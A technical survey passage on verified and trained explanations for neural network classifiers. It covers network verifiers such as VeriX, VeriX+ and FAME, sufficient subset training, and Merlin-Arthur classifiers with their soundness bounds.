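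Suppressor variables are a particular focus of the benchmark. These features contain no information about the class by themselves but help a model remove noise from other features. For example, suppose the signal is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, the first feature is the signal plus noise, and the second is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second feature from the first recovers the signal exactly, so a classifier needs both.

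Two definitions of relevance conflict in this example. The noise feature is independent of the class, so it is irrelevant under a benchmark that defines relevance as information about the class. But for an input with values 3 and 2, where the signal is +1, the only prime implicant explanation contains both features, because if we fix either one, changing the other can flip the decision. For example, the decision flips if the first stays at 3 and the second rises to 4. On a tetromino image, a network might likewise use background pixels to cancel correlated noise. A mask that includes these pixels would correctly identify pixels the network uses but score lower because they lie outside the shape.

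Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) used translucent watermarks to test whether five popular attribution methods assign importance to informative features, or whether suppression, novelty at test time or visual prominence also plays a large part. They trained deep learning models on three versions of a two-class image task. In the first version, the images have no watermark. In the second, the watermark depends on the class, so a network can use it as a shortcut. In the third, the watermark appears independently of the class, so it is only noise.

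The three versions would also suit optimised masks, but the scoring would need care. When the watermark depends on the class, a network may have learned to recognise the class from either the watermark or the object in the picture, each sufficient on its own. Both are then valid explanations, so the network may still use the watermark even if a method returns only the object. When the watermark is only noise, a mask may select it because the network responds to a meaningless pattern or because the mask has created an artefact like the bird's head. Running the network on the original image with only the watermark removed would help to distinguish these cases.

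## Certifying an explanation with a network verifier

A network verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a claim about the output. It either proves the claim for every input in the region or finds an input for which the claim is false. Researchers mostly use verifiers to test whether small changes to an image can alter its class. Verifiers can also check implicants, because an implicant must guarantee the decision throughout a region of inputs. The heuristic masks don't come with this guarantee. A verifier can provide it, but this takes much more computation.

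### Turning the definition into a query

A network verifier can check whether a set S of features is an implicant by searching for an input that keeps the features in S fixed but gets a different decision. If the verifier proves that no such input exists, S is an implicant. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample.

Exact verifiers translate the network into constraints. The weighted sums are already linear equations, so only the ReLUs need special treatment. For a ReLU with weighted sum t and output h = max(0, t), Ignatiev and colleagues wrote

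t = h − s, with h ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, and either h = 0 or s = 0

The extra variable s equals the negative part of t. If t = 2, then h = 2 and s = 0, and if t = −3, then h = 0 and s = 3. A yes/no variable for each neuron indicates whether h or s is zero. The encoding can leave out the final softmax because it doesn't change which class has the highest score. With more than two classes, a counterexample may belong to any class other than the predicted one. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) adds one yes/no variable per rival class so that a single query covers them all.

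Several types of solver can answer the query. SAT solvers handle only yes/no variables, which suits networks with binary weights and inputs. SMT solvers combine logic with arithmetic, and mixed-integer solvers handle linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. In the worst case, each has to consider every combination of ReLU states, about a billion for 30 neurons. Good solvers rule out most combinations in large groups, but they differ greatly in speed. On Ignatiev and colleagues' tiny networks for telling two MNIST digits apart, a mixed-integer solver took 53 seconds on average to find a prime explanation, while none of the SMT solvers found one within an hour.

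### Bounding each ReLU with straight lines

A faster method avoids splitting into cases. If t lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

max(0, t) ≥ 0, max(0, t) ≥ t, max(0, t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l)

These three lines form a triangle around the bend of the ReLU. Methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly pass such bounds through the layers to get a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin, the score of the predicted class minus that of a rival. If this function is positive throughout the region for every rival, the decision can't change there.

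The bounds can fail even when the decision is safe. Suppose the margin depends on a single free quantity t through two neurons:

margin = 0.3 − max(0, t) + ½ max(0, 2t)

The last two terms always cancel, so the true margin is 0.3 everywhere.

| Method | Lowest margin for t between −1 and 1 | Lowest margin for t between −0.2 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A separate range for each neuron | −0.7 | 0.1 |
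| Best linear bounds | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Exact search | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The first method allows for the impossible case where one neuron is at its maximum while the other is at 0. Linear bounds capture some of the connection between the neurons, enough to prove the decision safe over the narrow region but not over the wide one.

A verifier is *sound* if every property it certifies holds, and *complete* if it can certify every property that holds. Exact search is both, given enough time. Linear bounds are sound but incomplete, so a negative bound leaves open whether the property holds.

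Mask optimisation also relies on a convex relaxation, but its errors go in the opposite direction. A verifier's linear bounds enclose every output that the network can produce, so if they show that the prediction can't change, the chosen set is an implicant. Loose bounds make the explanation larger than necessary. In mask optimisation, the best distortion over relaxed masks can be lower than any actual set of features achieves. It can guide a search, but it proves nothing about the set obtained by rounding the mask, which may not be an implicant.

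### Freeing features one at a time

The deletion algorithm uses these checks to find a prime implicant explanation. It starts with every feature fixed and tries freeing them one at a time, in some order. Each time, the verifier checks whether the decision still holds whatever values the free features take. If the verifier proves that it does, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the algorithm fixes it again permanently. One pass is enough, because a feature that must stay fixed when more of the others are fixed must also stay fixed when fewer are.

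For (x1 AND x2) OR NOT x3 at the input (1,1,0), the order decides which explanation comes out.

| Order | First check | Second check | Third check | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | free 1: holds | free 2: holds | free 3: fails at (0,0,1) | {3} |
| 3, 1, 2 | free 3: holds | free 1: fails at (0,1,1) | free 2: fails at (1,0,1) | {1,2} |

Of the six possible orders, the two that begin with feature 3 lead to {1,2}, and the other four lead to {3}. Freeing an important feature early may force the algorithm to keep several others, so it makes sense to try freeing the features that seem least important first.

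Finding a minimum explanation requires a different algorithm. The one by Ignatiev and colleagues repeatedly proposes a smallest set of features consistent with the counterexamples found so far. At (1,1,0), it first proposes the empty set, and the verifier might return (0,0,1). This input differs from (1,1,0) in all three features, so every implicant must contain at least one of them. If the algorithm next proposes {1}, the counterexample (1,0,1) shows that an implicant must also contain feature 2 or 3. If it then proposes {2}, the counterexample (0,1,1) shows that an implicant must contain feature 1 or 3. Feature 3 is the only single feature that meets all three requirements, and the verifier confirms that {3} is an implicant. Only the empty set is smaller, and the first counterexample ruled it out, so {3} is a minimum explanation. The number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number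 of features, and an image can have hundreds of pixels.

### What a timeout costs

Users usually set a time limit for each check. If the verifier runs out of time, the deletion algorithm must keep the feature fixed, because freeing it without proof would lose the guarantee. The final set is still an implicant but may not be prime. Suppose the second check in the order 1, 2, 3 times out. Feature 2 then stays fixed, the attempt to free feature 3 fails at (0,1,1), and the algorithm returns {2,3}, even though feature 2 could be dropped. An "unknown" result from linear bounds has the same effect as a timeout.

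Timeouts are most likely late in the pass. *Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) points out that every freed feature enlarges the space the verifier has to search, which slows later checks. A large explanation may therefore mean that the network relies on many features or just that the verifier often timed out. A user can only tell which if the program reports the features it kept without finding a counterexample.

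### Allowing only small changes

Explanations for images become very large if the free pixels may take any value, as happened with the two-digit networks. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) warns that allowing unlimited changes to a text may make the explanation the whole input. Language networks represent each word as a point in a continuous space, and most points correspond to no word. The paper therefore allows only reasonable replacements for the words outside the explanation, such as the k words closest to the original. It then looks for an explanation that minimizes a quantity the user chooses, such as the explanation's length.

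For images, the usual restriction is a maximum distance ε. A set S is a *distance-restricted explanation* if f(y) = f(x) for every input y that agrees with x on S and satisfies

|y_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every feature i outside S

If ε covers the whole range of pixel values, the condition is the same as the definition of an implicant. A smaller ε makes the condition easier to meet and tightens the linear bounds.

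The choice of ε can change the explanation completely. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, each with brightness 0.6, and a classifier detects an object if the brightness values add up to at least 50. The sum is 60, so the free pixels can lose up to 10 in total without changing the classification.

| Largest allowed change ε | Pixels that can be free | Size of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| any value from 0 to 1 | 16 | 84 |
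| 0.2 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0 |

At ε = 0.1, the explanation is empty, although the classifier uses every pixel equally. The empty explanation means only that the decision is robust to small changes.

With ε = 0.05, a distance-restricted explanation guarantees that the decision stays the same if each pixel outside the explanation changes by at most 5% of the brightness range, in any combination. Larger changes, such as painting over the background, could still alter the decision, so the explanation doesn't show that those pixels are irrelevant. Because the guarantee covers only images that look much like the original, it largely avoids the problem of off-manifold inputs.

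The size of such an explanation also depends on how robust the network is. In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) compared an ordinary MNIST network with one trained on adversarial examples, using ε = 5%. For correctly classified digits, explanations averaged 177 pixels for the ordinary network and 128 for the adversarially trained one. These averages understate the difference because they leave out empty explanations, which made up 4% of the total for the ordinary network and 52% for the adversarially trained one. For digits that the ordinary network misclassified, the average was 399 pixels. A large explanation may therefore mean that the input lies close to the decision boundary.

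### VeriX and its successor

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) combines distance-restricted explanations with the deletion algorithm and the exact verifier Marabou. To choose the order in which to test pixels, the program changes each pixel separately, for example by setting it to 0, and measures how much the score of the predicted class drops. It tries to free the least sensitive pixels first. For every pixel that stays in the explanation, it reports a counterexample showing how the decision could change.

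For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of ten neurons each and ε = 5%, explanations found with the sensitivity order averaged 181 pixels and took 175 seconds. A random order gave 294 pixels in 157 seconds, so even a crude importance score was worth the extra time. The effect was weaker for a small convolutional network on GTSRB, a dataset of 32-by-32 colour images of German traffic signs. With ε = 0.5%, explanations averaged 357 pixels with the sensitivity order and 384 with a random one, and each took about 14 minutes.

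Wu and colleagues also replaced the exact verifier with DeepPoly's linear bounds. The average MNIST explanation grew from 181 to 331 pixels, while the time fell only from 175 to 106 seconds. For the traffic signs, the size rose by 8%, because linear bounds are often precise enough when ε is small. The linear bounds also made it feasible to explain much larger networks. For a traffic-sign network with 106,416 ReLUs and ε = 3%, each check took 8.5 seconds and each explanation took nearly two and a half hours.

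The VeriX paper compares its method with Anchors, which builds explanations from whole segments of an image. When each of 100 Anchors explanations was combined with 1,000 other images from the same data set, only 37 for MNIST and 15 for traffic signs kept the decision every time. The paper lists VeriX as 100% robust beside these figures, but that guarantee covers only changes of at most 5% or 0.5%. Replacing the background with another image is a far larger change, and VeriX explanations aren't guaranteed to withstand it either.

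The successor, VeriX+, improved both the order and the search. To order the pixels, it lets one at a time vary by up to ε and computes a lower bound on the score of the predicted class. Pixels with the highest bounds come first, since even the worst change to them lowers that score little. This is closer to what the verifier checks than setting a pixel to 0. VeriX+ also tries to free half of the remaining pixels in a single check and splits them further only if the check fails. This gives the same result as searching one by one in the same order, but takes fewer checks when many consecutive pixels in the order are free. It also tests the rival classes with the highest scores first, because a counterexample most likely belongs to one of them.

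The table gives average sizes in pixels and times in seconds, with ε = 5% for MNIST and 1% for the others. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs.

| Network | Pixels in the image | VeriX: size | VeriX: time | VeriX+: size | VeriX+: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 784 | 187 | 92 | 180 | 28 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 784 | 106 | 439 | 101 | 42 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 1,024 | 529 | 615 | 334 | 150 |
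| Traffic signs, convolutional | 1,024 | 569 | 1,898 | 356 | 251 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1,024 | 589 | 438 | 466 | 239 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1,024 | 665 | 1,617 | 554 | 371 |

Freeing pixels in groups accounts for most of the time saved, and the better order accounts for nearly all of the reduction in explanation size. Wu and colleagues also tested QuickXplain, an older algorithm for splitting the pixels into groups. With the original order, it gave somewhat smaller explanations for the traffic signs, but with the new order it made almost no difference. They suspect that the MNIST explanations barely shrank because they were already close to the minimum, but they can't confirm this with either program, because the deletion algorithm gives no lower bound on the size of a minimum explanation.

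### Lower bounds on the minimum explanation

Bassan and Katz provide such a bound for explanations without a distance limit. If changing one feature alone can flip the decision, every implicant must contain that feature. If changing two features together can flip it, every implicant must contain at least one of them. The verifier can find these single features and pairs with fairly easy queries, because each query fixes all but one or two features. The number of single features, plus the smallest number of features needed to include at least one from each remaining pair, is a lower bound on the size of the minimum explanation.

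At (1,1,0), no single change flips the output of the three-bit function. Changing features 1 and 3 together flips it, as does changing 2 and 3. Feature 3 is in both pairs, so the lower bound is 1. This proves that {3} is a minimum explanation and that {1,2} is at most twice the minimum size. Similarly, an explanation of seven features with a lower bound of five would be at most 1.4 times the minimum size.

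The theorem that rules out good approximations in the worst case still applies, but a program can sometimes show that its answer for a particular input is close to the minimum. If flipping the decision always takes changes to three or more features, the bound is 0, which is uninformative, unless one extends the search to larger groups. There are also many pairs to check, about 307,000 for an MNIST image. Bassan and Katz tested the method on networks that classify digits and items of clothing and found that single features and pairs gave good bounds. Their program often ran 40% faster than existing tools. They also explained decisions in terms of bundles of related features, which requires fewer checks and can be easier to read.

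### Verifying a smaller network instead

Shrinking the network also saves time. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) merges neurons that behave alike within the region in question. Suppose two neurons always output between 0.98 and 1, and a neuron in the next layer gives them weights 3 and 4. One merged neuron with the same range and weight 7 contributes between 6.86 and 7, which includes every value the original pair could contribute.

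The smaller network therefore outputs a range for each class instead of a number. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is at least as high as the highest score of every other class, the set is also sufficient in the original network. If the ranges overlap, the set may or may not be sufficient, as with linear bounds. The algorithm then splits some merged neurons and continues from its current explanation, from which it can only remove features. Once the network is detailed enough, the explanation is also prime for the original network. A user who stops earlier still has a valid explanation, though perhaps not a prime one.

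In their experiments, Bassan and colleagues obtained much smaller explanations than earlier verification methods did, in much less time. Merging neurons makes the checks less precise, but the explanations could still be smaller if exact checks on the full network often time out, because every timeout leaves a feature in the explanation.

### Freeing many pixels at once

The deletion algorithm has to process features one at a time, because two features may each be safe to free alone but flip the decision when both are free. At (1,1,0), one can free feature 1 or feature 3, but not both. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the linear bounds themselves, not just the verifier's yes-or-no answer. The bounds give the most that each free pixel can reduce the margin, and these reductions can be summed.

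In one example, the margin is 10 against one rival class and 20 against another. Three pixels can reduce the first margin by at most 2, 7 and 3, and the second by at most 8, 4 and 3. Freeing the first and third pixels together is safe because it reduces the margins by at most 5 and 11. Freeing the second pixel as well could reduce the first margin by as much as 12, which is more than the margin. Finding the largest safe group is NP-hard with more than two classes, so FAME adds pixels greedily, starting with the one that uses up the smallest share of any margin. The groups it found were nearly as large as the largest possible.

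The bounds are very loose if all pixels may vary at once, so FAME computes them for regions where only a limited number of pixels may vary in addition to those it has already freed. After freeing each group of pixels, it computes new bounds and tries to free more. The pixels that remain fixed form a valid explanation, which a final run of VeriX+ can make prime.

On three of four small networks, the combined method gave smaller explanations than VeriX+ alone, for example 114 pixels instead of 160 on a convolutional MNIST network. On the fourth, a fully connected traffic-sign network, the average size rose from 313 to 333. The largest speedup came from skipping the final VeriX+ run. For the convolutional traffic-sign network, FAME alone found explanations with 322 features in 7 seconds, while VeriX+ took 185 seconds to find prime ones with 338. So an explanation that may not be prime can be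 smaller than a prime one found by testing features in a worse order. Sizes from different papers are hard to compare. For the fully connected MNIST network, Boumazouza and colleagues report an average of 280 pixels for VeriX+ alone, whereas its developers had reported 180 at the same ε.

### The largest networks so far

Boumazouza and colleagues also explained decisions of ResNet-2B, a compact network with five convolutional layers and shortcuts between layers, trained on CIFAR-10. The exact method ran out of time or memory on every attempt. A single round of FAME freed an average of 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor. The paper reports a lower average, 241 freed pixels, for the complete procedure. The two averages can't come from the same images, because the procedure's last step never fixes a freed pixel again.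 The explanations contained about half of the image by the first figure and about three quarters by the second.

The guarantee also covers only changes up to ε = 2/255, about 0.8% of the brightness range, and the network had been adversarially trained against changes of exactly this size.

Boumazouza and colleagues describe their method as the first to scale to large networks while reducing explanation size. ResNet-2B has only about 6,000 neurons, going by the layer sizes they list. In 2022, VeriX with linear bounds had already handled a network with more than 100,000 ReLUs, though that network had no shortcut connections and the explanations were larger than an exact verifier would give. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes explanations that also fix which neurons are active. It states that its approach extends to convolutional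 networks and ResNets, but its experiments are a proof of concept.

According to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, verifiers now routinely certify robustness for moderately large convolutional networks and ResNets, although transformers remain difficult. But certifying robustness takes one query per rival class, whereas finding an explanation takes hundreds of checks or more. VGG-16, used in the Frank-Wolfe experiments on photographs, has about 13.5 million ReLUs and 150,528 input values. Even if each check took only 8.5 seconds, as it did for VeriX's largest network, freeing the values one by one would take about 15 days per photograph.

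### Combining a heuristic mask with a verifier

A mask could help the verifier by setting the order in which the algorithm tries to free features, starting with those that have the smallest mask entries. The guarantee doesn't depend on this order, so a bad mask would make the explanation larger but not false. Computing the mask would add little to the total time.

Several experiments support ordering the features by heuristic importance scores. The sensitivity order in VeriX is a simple heatmap, and it reduced MNIST explanations by nearly 40% compared with a random order. Bassan and Katz sort the features by the importance that a heuristic explanation method assigns to them. But none of these programs takes its order from a mask optimised for low distortion, so it is unknown whether Frank-Wolfe masks would do better than the bounds in VeriX+. They might, because they take into account how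 features work together, while VeriX and VeriX+ rank each pixel by its effect when it varies alone. But a mask minimises an average change in the score, while the verifier looks for the worst case. To match a distance-restricted explanation, the solver would at least have to draw its random values from within ε of the input. Masks with many entries of exactly 0 or 1 would also leave much of the order undecided, as in Connect Four, unless one averaged masks for several rates.

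A mask could also supply a candidate set. Ignatiev and colleagues noted in 2018 that their method can validate any heuristic's explanations and then minimise them further. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) develops this idea for classifiers that can be written as constraints, using the same deletion algorithm. For the three-bit function at (1,1,0) with k = 2, the Frank-Wolfe algorithm may select {1,3}. One check confirms that this set is an implicant. A second shows that feature 1 can be removed, and a third shows that feature 3 must stay, which leaves the prime explanation {3}.

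For an MNIST digit and a mask that selects 100 pixels, the same procedure would need at most 101 checks instead of 784, provided the first check succeeds. That check will often fail. Bassan and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the sets produced by heuristic methods were not sufficient, even for changes within a small distance. Without a distance limit, 100 pixels would almost certainly be too few, since the prime explanations were large even for the two-digit networks.

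If a check fails, the mask's ranking can still be used to find an implicant. Adding features to an implicant always gives another implicant, so a binary search can find the smallest number of top-ranked features that is sufficient. This takes about ten checks for 784 pixels, and the deletion algorithm can then remove superfluous pixels from the resulting set. The size of the set before deletion would also be a better test of the mask than the distortion curve, because it measures how many top-ranked features are needed to guarantee the decision.

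## Training networks to give explanations with guarantees

Heuristic masks and verifiers both explain a network that has already been trained. The masks have no guarantee, and the verifiers don't scale to large networks. The alternative is to train the network so that its explanations are easier to find or to trust. The Connect Four agents trained on hidden colours did this in part. Sufficient subset training goes further and trains the network to return a set of features along with its prediction. A Merlin-Arthur classifier decides from a few selected features alone, and a theorem bounds how informative those features are.

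### Sufficient subset training

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) begins with a further reason not to search for explanations after training. Deciding whether a sufficient set of at most k features exists is NP-complete even if the free features always take one fixed value, such as black. Approximation is also hard, because the long AND from the inapproximability proof works with one copy of each variable when free features are always 0.

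They therefore give the network two outputs that share the same hidden layers. One is the usual prediction, and the other is a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. The features with a number of at least 0.5 form the explanation S. During training, each input passes through the network twice. In the second pass, the features in S keep their values and the others take new ones. The loss has three terms:

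L = L_pred + λ·L_faith + ξ·L_card

- L_pred penalises a first prediction that differs from the true class.
- L_faith penalises a second prediction that differs from the first.
- L_card is the sum of the feature numbers. Without it, the network could simply return every feature.

The new values in the second pass can come from three sources. Baseline filling uses fixed values, such as black pixels. Probabilistic filling draws random values. Robust filling uses an adversarial attack to push the network towards a wrong answer, changing the free features by up to ε in ten gradient steps. Robust filling corresponds to the distance-restricted explanations of the previous section.

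Bassan and colleagues compared networks trained with robust filling (ε = 0.12) with three methods that explain ordinary networks after training. The methods were Anchors, SIS, which searches for sufficient input subsets, and a gradient-based search for masks. In the table, size is the average share of the input in the explanation. Faithfulness is the share of test images on which the explanation preserved the decision under attack.

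| Method | MNIST: size | MNIST: faithfulness | CIFAR-10: size | CIFAR-10: faithfulness | ImageNet: size | ImageNet: faithfulness | ImageNet: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0% | 97.5% | 20.9% | 86.5% | 20.3% | 88.9% | 119 |
| SIS | 2.4% | 98.1% | 0.9% | 84.6% | 0.15% | 77.3% | 262 |
| Gradient search | 40.4% | 97.6% | 60.7% | 92.4% | 79.0% | 90.9% | 267 |
| Sufficient subset training | 1.4% | 99.3% | 13.0% | 90.4% | 0.46% | 80.9% | 0.0001 |

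The explanations take almost no time to compute because they are a by-product of the prediction. But training took about 80 hours instead of 21 on ImageNet and more than six times as long as usual on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose by 0.15 percentage points on MNIST but fell by 1.96 on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet. Bassan and colleagues note that smaller values of λ and ξ would preserve accuracy, but perhaps make the explanations worse.

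The attack tests sufficiency but does not prove it, because some other change within ε may still flip the decision when the attack fails. The attack succeeded on almost one in five ImageNet images. A verifier could check the returned set if the network is small enough.

The comparison also favours the new method because its network was trained against the attack used in the test, while the other methods explained ordinary networks. Its MNIST explanations contain about 11 pixels, but the remaining 773 can change by at most 12% of the brightness range, so the digit stays legible. A network this robust might keep its decision even with no pixels fixed, and testing that case would show how much the 11 pixels contribute.

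When Bassan and colleagues tested the same explanations with black filling, the explanations preserved the decision for only 11.8% of digits, about the same as guessing among ten classes. When they trained with black filling instead, explanations grew to 23.7% of the image, or 186 pixels. These preserved 96.5% of decisions under black filling, and accuracy fell by 1.26 points.

Bassan and colleagues also trained BERT, a language model, to classify film reviews and pairs of sentences. With random words filling in for the rest of the text, the explanations preserved over 95% of decisions on both tasks, and accuracy fell by less than one point. For the sentence pairs, Anchors preserved only 35%. But the new explanations contained 50% of the words in the reviews and 54% in the sentence pairs. Bassan and colleagues attribute this size to the random words, which can easily reverse a meaning. The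 explanation output may also have barely moved from its random starting point, as happened on MNIST when they made ξ very small and it returned an arbitrary half of the pixels. If so, the network mostly learned to classify from whichever half of the words it kept.

### How a selector and a classifier can cheat

A set of features can preserve the decision without containing any evidence for it, because the choice of features can itself reveal the class. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, illustrate this with photographs of boats and islands, where sea and sky are equally common in both classes. If the selector shows only sea for every boat and only sky for every island, the classifier can get every image right, although neither feature distinguishes the classes. The loss in sufficient subset training has no term that penalizes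 encoding the class this way.

Wäldchen and colleagues observed this on images of the digits 1 to 5. When they trained a selector and a classifier only to cooperate, the error stayed low as the masks shrank, but the selected pixels became uninformative.

To fix this, they add a second selector meant to mislead the classifier, an idea from earlier work by Chang and colleagues. The three roles are named after characters in Arthurian legend, following a type of interactive proof in complexity theory.

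- Arthur is the classifier. He receives only the selected features and names a class or answers "Don't know!".
- Merlin selects features that help Arthur find the correct class.
- Morgana selects features that lead Arthur to a wrong class.

Arthur isn't told whether Merlin or Morgana made the selection. In the example, Morgana can select the sky from a photograph of a boat, and Arthur answers "island". Training penalises this mistake until Arthur answers "Don't know!" to sea or sky alone. Merlin then has to select part of the boat or the island. On the digits, adding Morgana eliminated the cheating. The error rose for small masks, as it should when a few pixels aren't enough to identify a digit.

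### Completeness, soundness and the bound

The theorem assumes that every input belongs to exactly one of two classes. It uses two error rates, both of which can be estimated on test data.

- *Completeness*: in each class, Arthur gives the correct answer from Merlin's features with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
- *Soundness*: in each class, Arthur gives the wrong class from Morgana's features with probability at most ε_s.

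An answer of "Don't know!" from Arthur counts as a failure for completeness but not for soundness. If Arthur always gave this answer, he would have perfect soundness but zero completeness, so neither figure means much without the other.

The bound concerns precision. Take the features that Merlin selects from one input, and draw another input at random from those that share them. The precision is the probability that both inputs belong to the same class. Averaged over all inputs, it satisfies

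precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)·ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)·ε_s/B)

B is the ratio of the more common class to the less common one. The asymmetric feature correlation κ describes the data, and the relative success rate α compares Morgana with Merlin. The mutual information between the selected features and the class is on average at least H − H_b(p), where p is the precision, H is the uncertainty about the class before seeing the features (at most one bit), and H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). For two equally common classes, the bound gives these values.

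| ε_c and ε_s | κ/α | Precision at least | Information at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.86 bits |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 bits |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.53 bits |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.61 | 0.03 bits |

An average precision of 0.98 also means that for at least 80% of inputs, Merlin's features have a precision of at least 0.9.

This guarantee differs from the one an implicant gives. It concerns the true class and realistic inputs, so it avoids the choice of filling that caused problems in the image experiments. But it doesn't ensure that the whole system returns the same class for every input containing these features, because Merlin may select other features when given a different input.

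The bound includes the constant κ because features can be spread out in one class and crowded together in the other. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example with 14 images. One class has six images with a different fish each, and one image with six different fruits. The other class has six images with one fruit each, and one with all six fish. Merlin selects a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second whenever there is one. Arthur learns this code, which fails only on the two crowded images, so ε_c and ε_s are both 1/7. Yet each fish and fruit appears once in each class, so the precision is only 0.5. With κ = 1, the formula would give a lower bound of 0.71, which is false. The correct value for this data set is κ = 6, which gives a bound of 0.36.

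The constant α compares how often the two selectors succeed on inputs that contain a feature Merlin uses to indicate a class. Morgana has to find such features in inputs from the other class. If she often misses them, α is small and the measured soundness looks better than it should.

### Frank-Wolfe provers and the experiments

Wäldchen and colleagues used the Frank-Wolfe algorithm for the two selectors, which they call provers. In one version, both provers search the k-sparse polytope for up to 200 steps per image, then set the k largest entries to 1 and the rest to 0. In another, both are U-Nets, neural networks that output a mask directly. A hybrid combines a U-Net Merlin with a Frank-Wolfe Morgana. The Frank-Wolfe Merlin minimises a loss that depends on the correct class, so for a new input the class has to come from another source, such as a first guess based on the full image.

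Arthur's training loss is a weighted sum of his errors on Merlin's masks and on Morgana's, with more than half the weight on Morgana's. The solver may stop at a poor mask, but the theorem allows for this. A poor mask from Merlin increases ε_c, which is measurable. A poor mask from Morgana does more harm because it hides a weakness in Arthur.

They compared the bound with the actual precision on two pairs of MNIST digits, 2 and 4, and 6 and 9. For small sets of pixels, the data contain several images that share the selected values, so they could estimate the precision directly. In one example, 13 images shared the pixels selected from a 4, and all of them were fours. The bound, which assumes that κ and α are of order 1, was always below the estimate. It was close for larger masks and far below for very small ones. With very small masks, Arthur tended to stop recognizing one of the two digits,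 which made completeness very poor for that class.

This result is consistent with the assumption about κ and α but doesn't measure either. It is also limited to simple images. In more complex data, where the guarantee would be most useful, a feature large enough to indicate the class will rarely occur twice, so nobody can check the guarantee this way.

A second experiment tested whether the system can hide a bias. Using census data, Wäldchen and colleagues trained it to accept only men while showing a single feature, and penalised Merlin for selecting "sex". Without a soundness requirement, Merlin selected "education" for men and "working hours" for women, and Arthur learned to infer sex from which feature he was shown. When they required soundness, a moderate penalty no longer kept "sex" out of the explanation. A severe penalty did, but completeness fell to 45%, and the system stopped discriminating.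 By contrast, ordinary networks that they trained to hide the feature from six common explanation methods still predicted sex with over 98% accuracy.

This experiment excluded "marital status" and "relationship", which correlate strongly with sex. With both features restored, Merlin mostly selected "relationship" under the severe penalty, and completeness was 71%. This agrees with the theorem, since "relationship" is informative, but the protection is limited because someone still has to decide whether using that feature is discrimination.

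### Objections and replies

Both methods explain only specially trained networks, so they don't help explain a network already in use. Wäldchen and colleagues concede that standard classifiers may be easier to train and more accurate, but reply that no method of explaining them afterwards is robust to manipulation. Their theorem would offer a partial workaround if an existing network's decisions replaced the true classes. It would then bound how well Merlin's features predict those decisions on realistic inputs, but wouldn't show how the network reaches them.

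The dependence on Morgana is harder to dismiss. Wäldchen and colleagues reply that she only has to find the features that Merlin uses, about as reliably as he does, so giving her the same algorithm with more steps or starting points should help. They also construct a case where this fails. Merlin's task is easy because his images have only k nonzero pixels, but Morgana has to find k pixels with a given sum among many, which is NP-hard. They expect such cases to be rare in real data. For small tables, Morgana can try every subset, since 14 features have only 3,432 subsets of size seven. For larger inputs, they suggest that an auditor run its own Morgana, who must be as powerful as the company's Merlin.

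Nobody can compute κ for most real data sets either. It is at most the number of different features that one input can contain, but that number grows like 2^d if any set of pixels counts as a feature. If Morgana is perfect, a second theorem avoids κ by leaving out the inputs on which Arthur fails with either prover. Merlin's features completely determine the class of the remaining inputs. In the example with fish and fruit, this leaves out the two crowded images. For the general case, Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that a set of features with large κ is hard to find even if one exists. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (2023) supports this by relating the search to finding dense subgraphs, a problem believed to be hard. This makes cheating through κ less likely, but the argument is about hard cases, and the search may still be easy on a particular data set.

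Training three players against each other can also be unstable. When Arthur became hard to fool, the U-Net version of Morgana tended to diverge, so the hybrid uses Frank-Wolfe for Morgana instead. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that their bound doesn't require training to converge, so one can stop at any point where completeness and soundness are both good.

### From pixels to concepts

Later work confirmed the concern about accuracy. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) trained the pixel version on larger image collections and then moved the game from pixels to concepts. A frozen network, CLIP, scores how well each image matches each entry in a list of words and phrases. Merlin and Morgana each select 32 of these concepts, and Arthur classifies the image using only the selected concepts' scores. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and COCOLogic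 tests logical rules about the objects in a photograph.

| Accuracy | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | COCOLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (ResNet-50) | 81.5% | 76.0% | 65.8% |
| Merlin-Arthur on pixels | 15.3% | 35.1% | 42.6% |
| Merlin-Arthur on concepts | 83.3% | 67.0% | 75.4% |

Soundness was above 96% in every case, even where the pixel version could hardly classify images. The concept version restored most of the accuracy, though on ImageNet it remained nine points behind the ordinary network. Part of the gain must come from CLIP, which had already been trained on a vast number of captioned images. A simpler classifier that used all the concepts and no provers reached 79.3% on CIFAR-100 and 69.0% on ImageNet.

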